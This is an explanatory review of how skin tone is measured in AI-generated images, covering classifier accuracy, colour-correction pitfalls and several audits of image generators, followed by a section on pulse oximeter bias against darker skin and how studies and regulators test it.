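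SkinToneCCV, which Matias and colleagues built for comparison, learns from detailed colour statistics instead of one average. It tended to choose shades 2 and 7, the most common labels in its training data. An auditor who used it could wrongly find two clusters of skin tones in generated images whose tones were evenly spread.

SkinToneNet is a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Its exact accuracy of 43% is slightly higher than the 38.8% agreement between human annotators. But it learned from the main annotator's labels and could copy that person's habits, so the higher figure does not show that it judges skin tone better than people do.

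The scores on Monk's example photographs are probably somewhat too high. The photographs show only 19 people, and the researchers used scores on them to choose among their networks. Casual Conversations v2, a collection of videos from Meta, is a more reliable test. SkinToneNet was exactly right for about one person in four in that collection.

Off-by-one accuracies are also hard to compare between scales. A six-category method by Groh and colleagues reached 74% on Casual Conversations v2, above SkinToneNet's 71%, but random guessing among six equally common categories gives 44%. They depend on the mix of skin tones too. If 90% of the people in a generator's images have shades 2 to 4, a program that always returns shade 3 has an off-by-one accuracy of 90%, even though it cannot tell shades apart.

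### Identity leakage

Matias and colleagues also show how easily a test can exaggerate accuracy. When they divided the photographs at random into training and test sets, the network DenseNet121 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its per-class accuracies) of 79.9%. This fell to 35.6% on people whose photographs it had never seen. The balanced accuracy of a simpler method, a random forest using colour statistics, fell from 88.9% to 16.8%.

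The cause is identity leakage, which occurs when photographs of the same person are in both the training set and the test set. The collection has about 12 photographs per person, all with the same label, so a classifier can score well by matching a test photograph to a person in the training set, without learning anything about skin tone in general. Assigning each person to only one of the two sets prevents this, and DenseNet121 then had a balanced accuracy of 43.5%.

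Matias and colleagues criticise earlier studies that reported accuracies of around 99% without discussing such problems. The people in generated images are new to the classifier, so an auditor who used one of those figures to correct a measured share would correct for far too little error.

### The face or the whole picture

SkinToneNet receives the whole photograph, including hair and background, because networks restricted to the skin did worse. The researchers suggest that shape and texture help under difficult lighting, as their annotators had also noticed. This is plausible, since the rest of a picture contains information about how bright the light is, but it also contains cues to race. Heat maps of the areas that influenced the network mostly highlighted skin, but they highlighted hair for two of the ten example faces.

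Poor cropping may also have handicapped the skin-only networks. According to the researchers' *Skin Tone In the Wild Dataset (STW)* repository, the "skin only" crops still contained beards, glasses and hair, which made the predicted skin tone darker. For one face with a thick beard and glasses, better cropping lightened the average colour by about 6 L* units, most of the 7.4 units that Cook and colleagues found for a typical Monk step. The repository also carries a warning that its code and data do not yet reflect the published results, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the comparison with cleaner crops.

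Jin and colleagues deliberately include cues related to race. They trained a network on synthetic faces generated from prompts that named six groups by geographic origin, such as Africans and Europeans, then combined the facial features it extracted with the skin colours. They reason that lighting changes the colour of a face but not its shape. However, a classifier that uses facial features can also match human labels better by reproducing the race effect that Cook and colleagues found in those labels, which would distort an audit of skin colour.

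Setting and hairstyle can also mislead a classifier, because image generators associate them with skin tone. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) prompted FLUX.1-dev for pale-skinned people, and 24.5% of the pictures showed pale skin. The rate was 82.5% when the prompt mentioned things like snow or night-time. Braided hair tended to make the skin darker. A classifier that relied on snow or braids would often be right about such pictures but would fail on a generator whose developers had removed the association, so an auditor might miss the improvement.

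### Single shades and broad bands

SkinToneNet's errors make the share of any single shade unreliable. Suppose that 20% of a generator's people have shade 5, 2% have shade 6 and the rest are lighter. Suppose also that the classifier labels 43% of each shade correctly, labels 22% one shade too dark and 22% one shade too light, and that larger errors can be ignored. The measured share of shade 6 is then

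0.43 × 2% + 0.22 × 20% = 5.3%.

This is more than twice the true share, and over four fifths of the faces labelled shade 6 are actually shade 5. Correcting all ten shares would require estimating the rates of 90 possible mistakes, and most test sets contain too few very dark or very light faces to do this well.

Combining shades into broad bands helps if few people are near the boundaries. In this example, the measured share of people with shade 6 or darker would still be 5.7% when the true share is 2%, because so many people have shade 5. Broad categories also do not guarantee accuracy on new pictures. A two-category method by Tadesse and colleagues had 89% accuracy on Skin Tone in the Wild but only 53% on Casual Conversations v2.

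Differences in average shade are more reliable, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. SkinToneNet could probably detect a difference of two shades between two generators if it did not make systematically different errors on their images. Detecting a difference of a few tenths of a shade would require hand-labelled images from both generators.

### The audit of face photographs

Matias and colleagues used SkinToneNet to audit eight well-known sets of face photographs, and published the measured share of each shade without correcting for the classifier's errors. They concluded that shade 6 or darker had no significant presence in any set, including FairFace and FACET, which other researchers had built to test whether software treats groups fairly.

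Human labels for FACET suggest otherwise. For *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) had three annotators label each of about 50,000 people, and each annotator chose at least two neighbouring Monk shades. Shade 7 was among the choices for 18% of the people and shade 8 for 10%. An annotator who chose only shade 7 and one neighbour chose nothing lighter than shade 6. If each shade is counted once per person, shades 6 to 10 make up about a quarter of the labels.

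The two sets of results do not cover exactly the same people. SkinToneNet could label only people whose faces the software detected, and 37% of the people in FACET have at least one "unknown" among their skin-tone labels. Even so, given the human labels, it is unlikely that darker skin is nearly absent from FACET.

The training photographs are one possible explanation. The researchers found only one openly available source for shades 7 to 10, CASIA-Face-Africa. A network that processes whole pictures might learn to associate that collection's cameras or backgrounds with dark skin, and then assign too light a shade to dark-skinned people in other photographs. SkinToneNet's 86% off-by-one accuracy on Monk's example photographs, which cover all ten shades, is evidence against an extreme version of this problem. A table of its errors by shade and source would show whether a milder version affected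 the audit.

The classifier is also probably more accurate on some of the audited sets than on others. SkinToneNet's training data included photographs from CelebA, FairFace and Labeled Faces in the Wild, but none from FACET or the other four sets. Some differences between the measured distributions could therefore come from the classifier having been trained on photographs from only some of the sets.

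### Tests on generated images

Skin Tone in the Wild contains no generated images, so SkinToneNet's accuracy in an audit of image generators is unknown. Lu's collection is more relevant to such an audit because FLUX.1-dev generated 5,509 of its 7,299 pictures. Six annotators sorted the pictures into six tones, from dark to pale, and Lu kept only those on which at least four agreed. With finer scales, including Monk's, annotators agreed on fewer than 30% of the pictures.

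A method based on the individual typology angle (ITA) labelled 24.8% of the pictures correctly, barely more than the 23.3% from always answering "dark". Five vision-language models labelled 40% to 49% correctly. They often labelled brown skin as dark, and tended to label pale skin and the two middle tones as brown or light. An auditor who used them might undercount people with medium skin. Part of this error came from the scoring, because the models gave one-word answers and Lu counted only words such as "beige" and "yellow" as medium.

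A network trained on part of the collection did much better, classifying 74.2% of pictures correctly and missing by more than one tone on only 2.2%. But most of its training and test pictures came from the same generator, and Lu does not describe any rule to prevent similar pictures from appearing in both sets. On Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of clinical photographs, the network was correct for only 30.6% and within one tone for 78.9%, although the two collections define their categories differently. The agreement rule also removed the most ambiguous pictures, which an auditor would have to label or report as unclear.

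Jin and colleagues tested their classifier on about 2,300 human-labeled synthetic faces from a TikTok collection that is not public. They report a precision of 90%, compared with 36% for an earlier pixel-based method, counting labels within one Monk shade as correct. They then audited nine generators using five bands of two shades each. An error of one shade, which the test counted as correct, puts a face in the wrong band about half the time. In the audit, skin tone failed to match the prompt in 67% of cases on average, compared with 3% for gender. The researchers blame inaccurate captions in the generators' training data, but some of the mismatches are probably classifier errors.

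Other checks suggest that skin tone is much harder to label than gender. *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023) compared labels from the vision-language model BLIP-2 with hand labels on 750 images. BLIP-2 matched the hand labels for gender on 99.9% of images but for skin tone on 63.4%, even with only three skin-tone categories. *DALL-Eval* compared pixel methods with human estimates on 78 images from Stable Diffusion. The best method isolated the face carefully and adjusted for lighting, but 78 images are too few to establish how often it errs on each shade.

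An imperfect classifier can still support a finding about a large difference. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on Monk's example photographs. It chose the exact shade in 35% of its answers and the correct band, out of three broad ones, in 81%. They then used it to label 2,515 generated portraits of people in 210 occupations, whom the prompts described as coming from high-income or low-income families. Skin in the low-income portraits was darker by about 1.5 shades for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, 1.6 for GPT-5 Image-mini and 0.8 for Grok 2.

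The researchers acknowledge that they tested GPT-5 mini only on real photographs. Random mistakes could not produce such consistent differences, but GPT-5 mini might label people as darker if they wear shabby clothes or stand in a dim room. Prompts that required a plain background and a neutral expression still gave differences of 1.4, 1.5 and 0.6 shades, so the background is probably not the main cause, but clothing could have contributed.

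The shares of light-skinned people in the same audit are much less certain. Maurya and colleagues count shades 1 to 5 as light, so they classify 59.7% of GPT-5 Image-mini's low-income portraits as light-skinned. The median label for those portraits was shade 5, at the boundary. If GPT-5 mini labels generated faces half a shade too dark or too light on average, the true share could differ from the published one by roughly 20 percentage points.

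## Measuring skin colour from pixels in two commercial image generators

An auditor who has no human labels can measure the colour of generated skin directly, but must then decide how much of that colour comes from the skin and how much from the light. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) tried this on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Balestri found that both generators draw mostly light-skinned people, and that the people Gemini draws have somewhat darker skin. The first finding is probably right, but the size of the difference between the generators depends on several colour corrections that Balestri did not check against human judgment.

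### Four neutral prompts

The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". The two generators each produced 400 images per prompt, for a total of 3,200. DeepFace, the package that Gupta and Brown used, labelled gender, race and age. A separate pipeline measured skin colour and converted it to the nearest shade on each of three scales: the Monk scale, a six-colour version of the Fitzpatrick scale, and PERLA, an 11-shade palette from survey research in Latin America.

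| Prompt | Men, Gemini | Men, GPT Image | Mean Monk shade, Gemini | Mean Monk shade, GPT Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a human being | 13.5% | 99.2% | 4.16 | 3.50 |
| a person | 1.0% | 63.7% | 5.14 | 3.52 |
| an individual | 10.2% | 92.0% | 4.46 | 3.85 |
| someone | 0.5% | 27.5% | 4.49 | 3.42 |

DeepFace labelled 93.7% of the people in Gemini's images as women, compared with 29.4% in GPT Image's. It labelled 95.9% of the people in Gemini's images and 96.9% in GPT Image's as white, and estimated their average ages as 26.5 and 31.7, respectively.

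The gender result is reliable even if DeepFace mislabelled some faces. If it made the same errors on both generators, they would only have made the measured gap of 64 percentage points smaller than the true one. To produce such a gap where none existed, DeepFace would have to mislabel most of the women or most of the men from one generator. The skin-colour results need more scrutiny, because the measured difference is only about one Monk shade and the pipeline changes the colours before measuring them.

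### Contrast and white balance

The first step adjusts the contrast to even out extreme lighting. The software divides the picture into tiles and, within each tile, spreads the lightness values over more of the range from black to white, up to a set limit. Balestri applied this to L*, the CIELAB lightness value, and averaged the result with the original picture in equal parts.

But L* is also the main measure separating light skin from dark. After the adjustment, a cheek's lightness depends partly on what surrounds it. A cheek next to dark hair is among the brightest things in its tile and stays bright, while a cheek next to a white wall is among the darkest and becomes darker. If the adjustment lowered a cheek's L* from 75 to 65, averaging it with the original would give 70, which is still a shift of 5 units, or about two thirds of a typical Monk step. The comparison between generators would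 still be valid if the adjustment affected both sets of images equally, but not if one generator tended to produce pale backgrounds and the other dark ones.

The second step, white balance, removes colour casts such as the orange of a sunset. Balestri excluded the face, treated the brightest background pixels as white, and applied the resulting correction to the whole picture. Many white-balance programs instead assume that the average colour of a picture should be grey, which fails when a face fills much of the frame.

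This correction works only if the brightest part of the background is white. Suppose it is a beige wall with red, green and blue values of 240, 225 and 200. Making the wall neutral raises green by 7% and blue by 20% across the picture, so a face with values of 220, 180 and 150 becomes 220, 192 and 180. The face's L*, which measures lightness, rises from 76 to 80, and its b*, which measures yellowness, falls from 21 to 10, so the software has removed part of the skin's own colour.

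An auditor could in principle separate skin colour from the effect of lighting in a photograph, because the real lamp had a particular colour and the photographer could have placed a grey card beside the sitter. A generated scene has no real lamp or camera, and the light on the face need not match the light on the wall.

Brightness is ambiguous in a similar way, because darker skin in strong light and lighter skin in weak light can have the same pixel values. *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation* (2022) proposes TRUST, which estimates lighting from the whole scene instead of a tightly cropped face. In *True to Tone?* (2026), Schneider, Menezes and colleagues tried to copy skin colours from 827 studio portraits to virtual characters, with and without TRUST. Colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin, although rendering the characters may have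 caused some of the error.

White balance correction is still sensible, since viewers also allow for coloured light. Balestri inspected the corrected pictures and found that most looked more consistent. Balestri also states that uncorrected pixels make skin look too dark and so hide part of the bias towards light skin, but gives no uncorrected averages. Publishing the mean Monk shade before and after each step would have shown how much of the result came from the corrections.

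### Shadows, masks and make-up

The pipeline next finds landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, and uses them to draw a mask over the cheeks, jaw, nose and forehead, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth. According to the caption of an example, the mask also excludes facial hair, but none of the steps in the paper detects a beard. Any beard left inside the mask would darken the reading, mostly for GPT Image, which drew far more men. But GPT Image's readings were the lighter ones, so beards can't explain the difference between the generators and may have hidden part of it.

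The software then sorts the skin pixels into four clusters of similar colour. Starting with the largest, it adds clusters until they cover at least 36% of the skin, then averages their colours. This removes small highlights and deep shadows. On a face lit from one side, however, the result may depend on whether the bright or the dark side has more pixels. *Beyond Skin Tone* describes another rule, which keeps the three lightest of five clusters. It discards beards and shaded areas but tends to give lighter readings.

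Even a moderate shadow can change a skin-tone category. Skin with an L* of 60 and a b* of 15 has an individual typology angle (ITA) of 33.7°, which is "intermediate". A shadow that cuts the light by about 28% lowers L* to 52 and b* to roughly 13.4. The angle is then 8.5°, which is "brown", two categories darker. Balestri matched colours to the nearest shade instead of using ITA, which helps in this case. If the skin has an a* (redness) of 12, the same shadow moves the face by one Monk shade, from 6 to 7.

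A pixel method can do badly when the lighting varies a lot, as it does in Lu's collection of mostly generated pictures. The ITA method that Lu tested also used the largest colour cluster, but did not correct for light. Its mean squared error was 5.9, so it was typically off by more than two of the six tones. The five vision-language models had mean squared errors between 0.9 and 1.4. In one picture, red light covers most of a woman's visible skin, and only a small area outside the light suggests that she is pale. Lu deliberately chose difficult lighting, so a pixel method would probably do better on Balestri's images.

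Make-up also affects the measurements, but it is unclear whether this is an error. Balestri noticed that the generated women often wore blush and warm-toned make-up, which made the measured skin redder and shifted it towards darker shades. Balestri considers this a legitimate influence because the blush lies on skin inside the mask. That is reasonable if the audit measures colours on the screen. But the contrast and white-balance steps are meant to remove the effects of light and reveal the complexion, and most viewers would not count blush as part of someone's complexion. The final measurement matches neither the colour on the screen nor the complexion, because it corrects for some of the lighting but still includes make-up.

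Blush can change the label without darkening the skin. Skin with an L* of 67, an a* of 10 and a b* of 18 is closest to Monk shade 5. If blush raises a* to 16, the closest is shade 6, because Monk's light shades contain very little red. People may instead see pinker skin as lighter, since Cook and colleagues' volunteers with pinker skin tended to rate themselves slightly lighter than others with the same L*.

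Balestri suggests that make-up may partly explain why women had darker readings than men. The published averages, which are given by prompt rather than by gender, offer little support for this suggestion. At least 99% of the people in Gemini's images were women for both "a person" and "someone", yet the mean Monk shades for those prompts differ by 0.65. For GPT Image, "someone" produced both the highest share of women and the lightest mean shade. Comparing women with men across both generators would largely compare Gemini with GPT Image, because Gemini produced 76% of all the women and GPT Image 92% of all the men.

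### The nearest shade

In the last step, the software chooses the shade with the smallest colour difference, or ΔE, from the measured skin. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) explains that the designers of CIELAB wanted distances in it to approximate the differences people see. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* also uses ΔE to measure how much skin colour varies among generated people of one race.

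Balestri describes the distance as Euclidean, the simple formula given earlier, in one place and as CIEDE2000 in another. CIEDE2000 is a later formula that corrects for the eye's uneven sensitivity to different colours, and it can pick a different shade. For a pale face with an L* of 80, an a* of 8 and a b* of 10, the nearest Monk shade is 4 by the Euclidean formula and 2 by CIEDE2000. Neither is a good match, since even shade 4 is 13 Euclidean units away. Reporting these distances in an audit would show readers how well the palette fitted the faces.

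The tint of a pale face can matter more than its lightness. If b* in this example is 8, the nearest shade is 2 by either formula. If b* is 16, the nearest shade is 5, so the face would count as three shades darker with the same L*. The white-balance error with the beige wall changed b* by more than 8. Lighting is a problem for the palette too. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) points out that Monk's reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting.

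This sensitivity to tint may explain an inconsistency in the results. Balestri writes that Gemini's readings vary considerably more than GPT Image's on both the Monk and PERLA scales. The published standard deviations support this on PERLA for all four prompts, but on the Monk scale they are larger for GPT Image on three of the four. For "a person", they are 1.48 Monk shades for GPT Image and 0.61 for Gemini. Small differences in tint could scatter GPT Image's pale faces over several of Monk's light shades, so the Monk figures are poor evidence that it draws a wider range of complexions.

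Gemini's average skin colour fell on the darker side of all three scales for every prompt. This agreement is limited evidence that the measurements are accurate, because the software measured one colour per face and looked it up in three palettes. A mistake in the white balance or the mask would affect all three results.

### Race labels and skin readings

DeepFace offers a more independent comparison, because it learned from labelled photographs and does not use the measured skin colour. The two instruments seem to disagree in opposite directions for the two generators:

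| | Gemini | GPT Image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFace: white | 1,535 | 1,550 |
| DeepFace: Black | 0 | 38 |
| DeepFace: any other label | 65 | 12 |
| Colour reading: Fitzpatrick IV, V or VI | about 245 | about 4 |

In Gemini's images, about 15% of the people have a colour reading of type IV or darker, but DeepFace labelled only 4% as anything other than white. DeepFace must therefore have labelled as white at least 180 people whose colour reading is type IV or darker.

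Both could be correct, because many white people have olive or tanned skin. Warm light or make-up could also have darkened the readings. Or DeepFace may be wrong about race. It must assign each face a label from a fixed list, and it may label an ambiguous face "white" because of the face's shape or hair. In Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's test, which left out Latino and Middle Eastern faces, DeepFace's race label differed from the one in the prompt for roughly one face in eight.

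For the prompt "a person", Gemini produced almost only women, with very similar skin readings. If their features were also similar and DeepFace misjudged them, the same error could appear in hundreds of images, and the paper's significance tests would not reveal it.

In the GPT Image set, DeepFace labelled 38 people as Black, but only about four people in the whole set had a reading of type IV or darker, so about 34 or more of the 38 had readings of type III or lighter. Some Black people have light skin, but such a high proportion suggests that one of the instruments was wrong. DeepFace may have labelled people as Black who do not look Black, or the pipeline may have made dark skin too light. The contrast adjustment could contribute to the second error, because it can brighten a dark face that fills most of a tile.

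Looking at those 38 pictures would probably settle the matter. The paper reports a visual inspection of the corrected pictures but no comparison with human labels for gender, race, age or skin tone. Balestri published the images, measurements and code, so other researchers could check the disputed cases and a random sample from each generator.

For now, the skin readings support only a limited conclusion. GPT Image rarely draws dark-skinned people in response to these prompts; its race labels and colour readings agree on at least that. The people Gemini draws probably have darker skin on average, but the gap of one Monk shade is small enough that lighting, tint and make-up could have changed it considerably.

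### Lightness and hue

A single light-to-dark scale mixes up some of these effects, and a second number can help to separate them. Thong and colleagues, in *Beyond Skin Tone*, record L* together with the hue angle:

hue angle = arctan(b*/a*).

For skin, the hue angle lies between 0° (pure red) and 90° (pure yellow). They count skin as light when L* is above 60 and as yellow when the hue angle is above 55°. They chose L* over ITA because ITA and the hue angle both depend on b*, so they would partly measure the same thing.

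The hue angle can separate faces with the same ITA. With a b* of 15, an a* of 12 gives a hue angle of 51° and an a* of 8 gives 62°, on opposite sides of the 55° boundary. In the blush example above, the hue angle falls from 61° to 48° while L* stays the same. An auditor using the hue angle could see that the skin had become redder, whereas the Monk scale would only show darker skin.

The hue angle is also less sensitive to shadows. When light weakens without changing colour, a* and b* fall in roughly the same proportion, so their ratio, which determines the hue angle, barely changes. Thong and colleagues measured portraits that a neural network had relit from different directions and at different strengths. L* changed by up to 6 units, enough to move many faces across the boundary between light and dark at an L* of 60, but the hue angle remained stable. Coloured light does change the hue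 angle, so measuring it still requires a good white balance. The beige-wall correction, for example, lowers the angle from about 64° to 50°.

Thong and colleagues accept these effects because they want to measure apparent colour, the colour that a computer-vision model receives, including the effects of lighting and make-up. They applied the measure to 10,000 faces from each of two generators, StyleGAN3 and P2, both trained on the FFHQ photograph collection. About two thirds of the generated faces were light, and more than four fifths were on the red side. Faces that were both dark and yellow made up less than 5% for each generator, similar to their share in FFHQ.

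Other researchers use hue to correct the light-to-dark label itself. *TrustSkin* (2025) notes that ITA tends to label brown skin as medium when strong light raises the skin's L*. The paper's method assigns such pixels to the dark category if their hue and RGB values fall within a range defined as brown. This may help with overexposed faces, but it depends on someone choosing a suitable range of browns.

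### Comparing two pictures of the same person

An auditor can avoid naming shades by checking whether one picture shows lighter skin than another. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) did this in *New Job, New Gender?* with a method called BiasPainter. They gave six image generators 54 photographs of real people and asked for edits such as "a person who is a lawyer". The 228 prompts did not mention race, gender or age, so they treated any large change in those attributes as a sign of bias.

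To measure skin colour, BiasPainter removes the background, eyes and mouth, averages the greyscale value of the remaining face, and subtracts the average for the original photograph. It then divides the difference by 20, so a score of 1 means the skin became 20 greyscale levels lighter. In the original photographs, white and Black people differed by 30 levels on average.

This design avoids several of Balestri's difficulties. It needs no palette, and features that the edit doesn't change, such as the person's natural colouring, largely cancel out. It is also easy for people to check. Five annotators judged, for 100 pairs of pictures, whether the second person's skin was lighter, darker or not significantly different. They also checked age and gender this way, and Wang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 90.8%.

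The accuracy figure is probably too high for ordinary pairs. For skin tone, the researchers chose 50 pairs with scores above 1 or below −1, and 50 with scores between −0.2 and 0.2. They left out the pairs between these ranges, where mistakes are most likely. They also did not report a separate accuracy for skin tone.

Changes in lighting during the edit also affect the skin score. When the generator InstructPix2Pix turned people into bartenders, the average score was −2.18, a drop of about 44 greyscale levels. That is more than the average difference between the white and Black people in the original photographs. Dim bar lighting seems at least as likely to explain the drop as a change of race. *New Job, New Gender?* nevertheless calls the number a race bias score, which is a stronger claim than greyscale values can support.

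Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, also compared prompts, but they classified skin colour by Monk shade. They generated many portraits with Stable Diffusion XL for each of 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon", and aligned the faces. They combined the portraits for each prompt into one composite by taking the median value at each pixel position. The software isolated the skin in the composite, found its median colour and chose the nearest Monk shade.

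All 40 composites, including the doctors, bankers and politicians, had shades between 5 and 9, and the judge, the nurse and the professor were all shade 6. In Balestri's audit, the people generated by GPT Image averaged about 3.6. Stable Diffusion XL may well generate darker people than GPT Image, but the audits also measured skin colour differently. Ding and colleagues did not brighten or white-balance their pictures, and shades 5 and 6 are so far apart that the nearest-shade rule assigns any skin with an L* much below 66 to shade 6 or darker. Monk readings from the two audits are therefore not comparable, even though both use the same ten colours.

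Differences between groups within the GLEaN audit are more informative. Composites for criminal and marginalised groups were mostly shades 7 to 9, while those for white-collar jobs were mostly 5 or 6. Social group accounted for 59% of the variation in shade. Random errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but it could have been exaggerated if the images showed prisoners in darker settings than executives, because the measurements do not separate the effect of the setting from skin colour.

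The composites can also exaggerate differences, because a median follows the majority. If 55% of the faces for a prompt are light and 45% are dark, most skin pixels in the composite will be light. If the proportions are reversed, most will be dark, although only one face in ten has changed. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a composite hides the variation among the faces used to make it. An auditor who wants to know how often a generator draws dark-skinned people has to measure the individual portraits.

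The GLEaN audit also found that OpenFace, a program that classifies facial expressions, gave higher anger scores to composites with darker skin. Ding and colleagues attribute this to Stable Diffusion XL, but OpenFace could have contributed. When Thong and colleagues digitally darkened the skin in portraits of smiling people, Amazon's classifier recognised 88.8% of the smiles, down from 92.8%, and Microsoft's recognised 95.6%, down from 97.3%. Testing OpenFace on the same faces with lighter and darker skin would show whether it has a similar error.

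## Pulse oximeters and the testing of a device that errs with skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Like a pixel-colour pipeline, it works from light that skin has altered, and its error depends partly on how dark the skin is. But doctors can check an oximeter against a blood sample, so researchers know much more about its errors than about those of skin-tone classifiers. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a test for these errors that is far stricter than the checks in most image audits.

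### Two colours of light

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changes colour as it takes up oxygen. Without oxygen it absorbs more red light, and with oxygen it absorbs more infrared. The oximeter shines both through the finger. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so a small part of the absorption pulses, while the part due to skin, bone and other tissue stays constant. The device compares the two colours by calculating

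R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared).

R rises as oxygen falls. To convert it to a percentage, manufacturers calibrate the device on healthy volunteers, who breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers take blood samples. A common textbook approximation of the resulting curve is

oxygen saturation (%) = 110 − 25 × R,

where saturation is the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. An R of 0.4 gives 100%, and an R of 0.72 gives 92%.

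Skin colour can bias the reading because the red lamp emits a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The remaining light has a longer average wavelength, at which haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less. With a single wavelength, skin colour would in principle cancel out, because melanin would dim the pulsing and the steady light in the same proportion. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry* describes a simulation in which the width of the band affected the size of the bias. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on live pigs in which pigment made red-light absorption less sensitive to changes in oxygen.

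A weaker response makes the readings too high. Suppose pigment shrinks every rise in R above 0.4 by a tenth. At a true saturation of 92%, R is then 0.688 instead of 0.72, and the device shows 92.8%. At a true saturation of 80%, it shows 82%, so the error grows as the patient gets worse. If the device is calibrated mostly on light-skinned volunteers, readings for dark-skinned patients keep the full error. Because a single curve can't fit both groups, calibrating on a mixed group would split the error, with readings slightly too low for light skin and slightly too high for dark skin.

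### Hidden low oxygen in hospital records

Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. They searched hospital records for oximeter readings and arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other. Among oximeter readings of 92% to 96%, they counted those whose matching blood sample showed a saturation below 88%. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, or hidden low oxygen.

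| Records | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

These percentages are shares of reassuring readings, not of patients with low oxygen. If low oxygen was more common among the Black patients, their percentage would have been higher even with an oximeter that erred equally for everyone. A systematic review, *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, notes that such studies use different denominators and the underlying rate of low oxygen may differ between groups. Even so, 17 of the 18 retrospective studies it covers found some inaccuracy related to ethnicity.

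*Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2024) lists other weaknesses of hospital records: badly timed blood samples, inconsistent definitions of saturation, and the use of self-reported race in place of skin colour. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a retrospective single-hospital study that did rate skin colour, found no trend towards larger errors in darker skin. It concludes that the differences were within the device's expected error and not clinically significant. But expected error is mostly random, and a small error that always favours one group can matter even when random errors are larger.

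### Measuring skin and blood together

The largest of the recent prospective studies avoids most of these problems. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five cheap fingertip models that England's National Health Service (NHS) had given to Covid patients to use at home. They recruited 903 patients in 24 intensive care units and deliberately over-represented people with darker skin. Staff put two of the models on the same hand, recorded the readings, and took a blood sample immediately afterwards. This produced 11,018 oximeter readings paired with blood results. A handheld instrument measured skin colour on the back of the hand, and the researchers converted the measurement to the individual typology angle (ITA), which is higher for lighter skin.

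At the same true saturation, all five models gave higher readings on darker skin. The average difference between a typical dark-skinned patient (ITA −44°) and a typical light-skinned one (46°) was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The oximeters also read too low at high saturation and too high at low saturation. Darker skin could therefore bring the reading closer to the truth for a patient with plenty of oxygen, but it made the overestimate worse for a patient short of oxygen.

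This pattern helps to explain why another prospective study, EquiOx, seems much less alarming. The study compared 1,760 readings with blood samples from 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025), the median reading was 1.7 points too low, and readings were too low in every skin-colour group. Darker skin raised the reading by 0.5 points relative to lighter skin, so the oximeter was on average more accurate for darker-skinned patients. But one reading in five was too high, and such readings were more common in patients with dark skin or low oxygen. The effect of skin colour was in the same direction as in the English study and close to the smallest difference found there. Only 14% of the EquiOx patients had dark skin, which limits how precisely the study could measure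 this effect.

Results also vary between devices. Martin and colleagues cite a laboratory study of 11 fingertip oximeters in which nine did worse on the darkest skin. They also cite two earlier prospective studies of about 400 patients each. One found a larger bias in darker skin, and the other found no effect. Medical Economics (2025) describes a trial by the manufacturer Masimo that reported equal performance across skin tones, though the full results had not yet been published. A sensor without the bias may therefore be possible, but a finding about one model is weak evidence about others.

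The patients in the English study were critically ill, and poor circulation in the fingers can increase the bias, so the differences may be smaller among people at home, for whom the NHS had bought the devices. Only 16% of the blood samples had oxygen levels of 92% or below, so the estimates for the most dangerous levels are imprecise.

### A small error at a cut-off

Errors of one or two points matter because patients and doctors act on cut-offs. NHS guidance advised Covid patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower.

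In an invented example, an oximeter has no average error on light skin and a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A light-skinned patient with a true saturation of 92% will get a falsely reassuring reading above 94% about 16% of the time. If the device reads 1.5 points higher on dark skin, a dark-skinned patient with the same saturation will get such a reading about 40% of the time. At a true saturation of 96%, the chance of a false alarm, meaning a reading of 94% or lower, is about 16% on light skin and 4% on dark skin.

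Martin and colleagues found differences of this kind in all five models. Among typical light-skinned patients with a saturation of 92% or lower, between 1.2% and 26.9% of readings were above 94%, depending on the model. Among typical dark-skinned patients, the range was 7.6% to 62.2%. Even the model with the smallest relative difference missed low oxygen 2.3 times as often in dark-skinned patients as in light-skinned ones.

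The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy hardly registers this. Manufacturers report the root mean square error, for which

(root mean square error)² = (average error)² + (random error)².

In the invented example, the root mean square error is 2.0 points on light skin and 2.5 on dark skin, a small increase compared with the increase in missed cases. The error can even be the same for both groups. If a sensor reads 0.75 points too low on light skin and 0.75 too high on dark skin, with a random error of 1.4 points, its root mean square error is 1.6 on each. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports the same figure, 1.6%, as the new sensor's accuracy "across diverse skin tones". The sensor may well perform evenly, but this figure can't establish that because it doesn't show whether readings are too high or too low.

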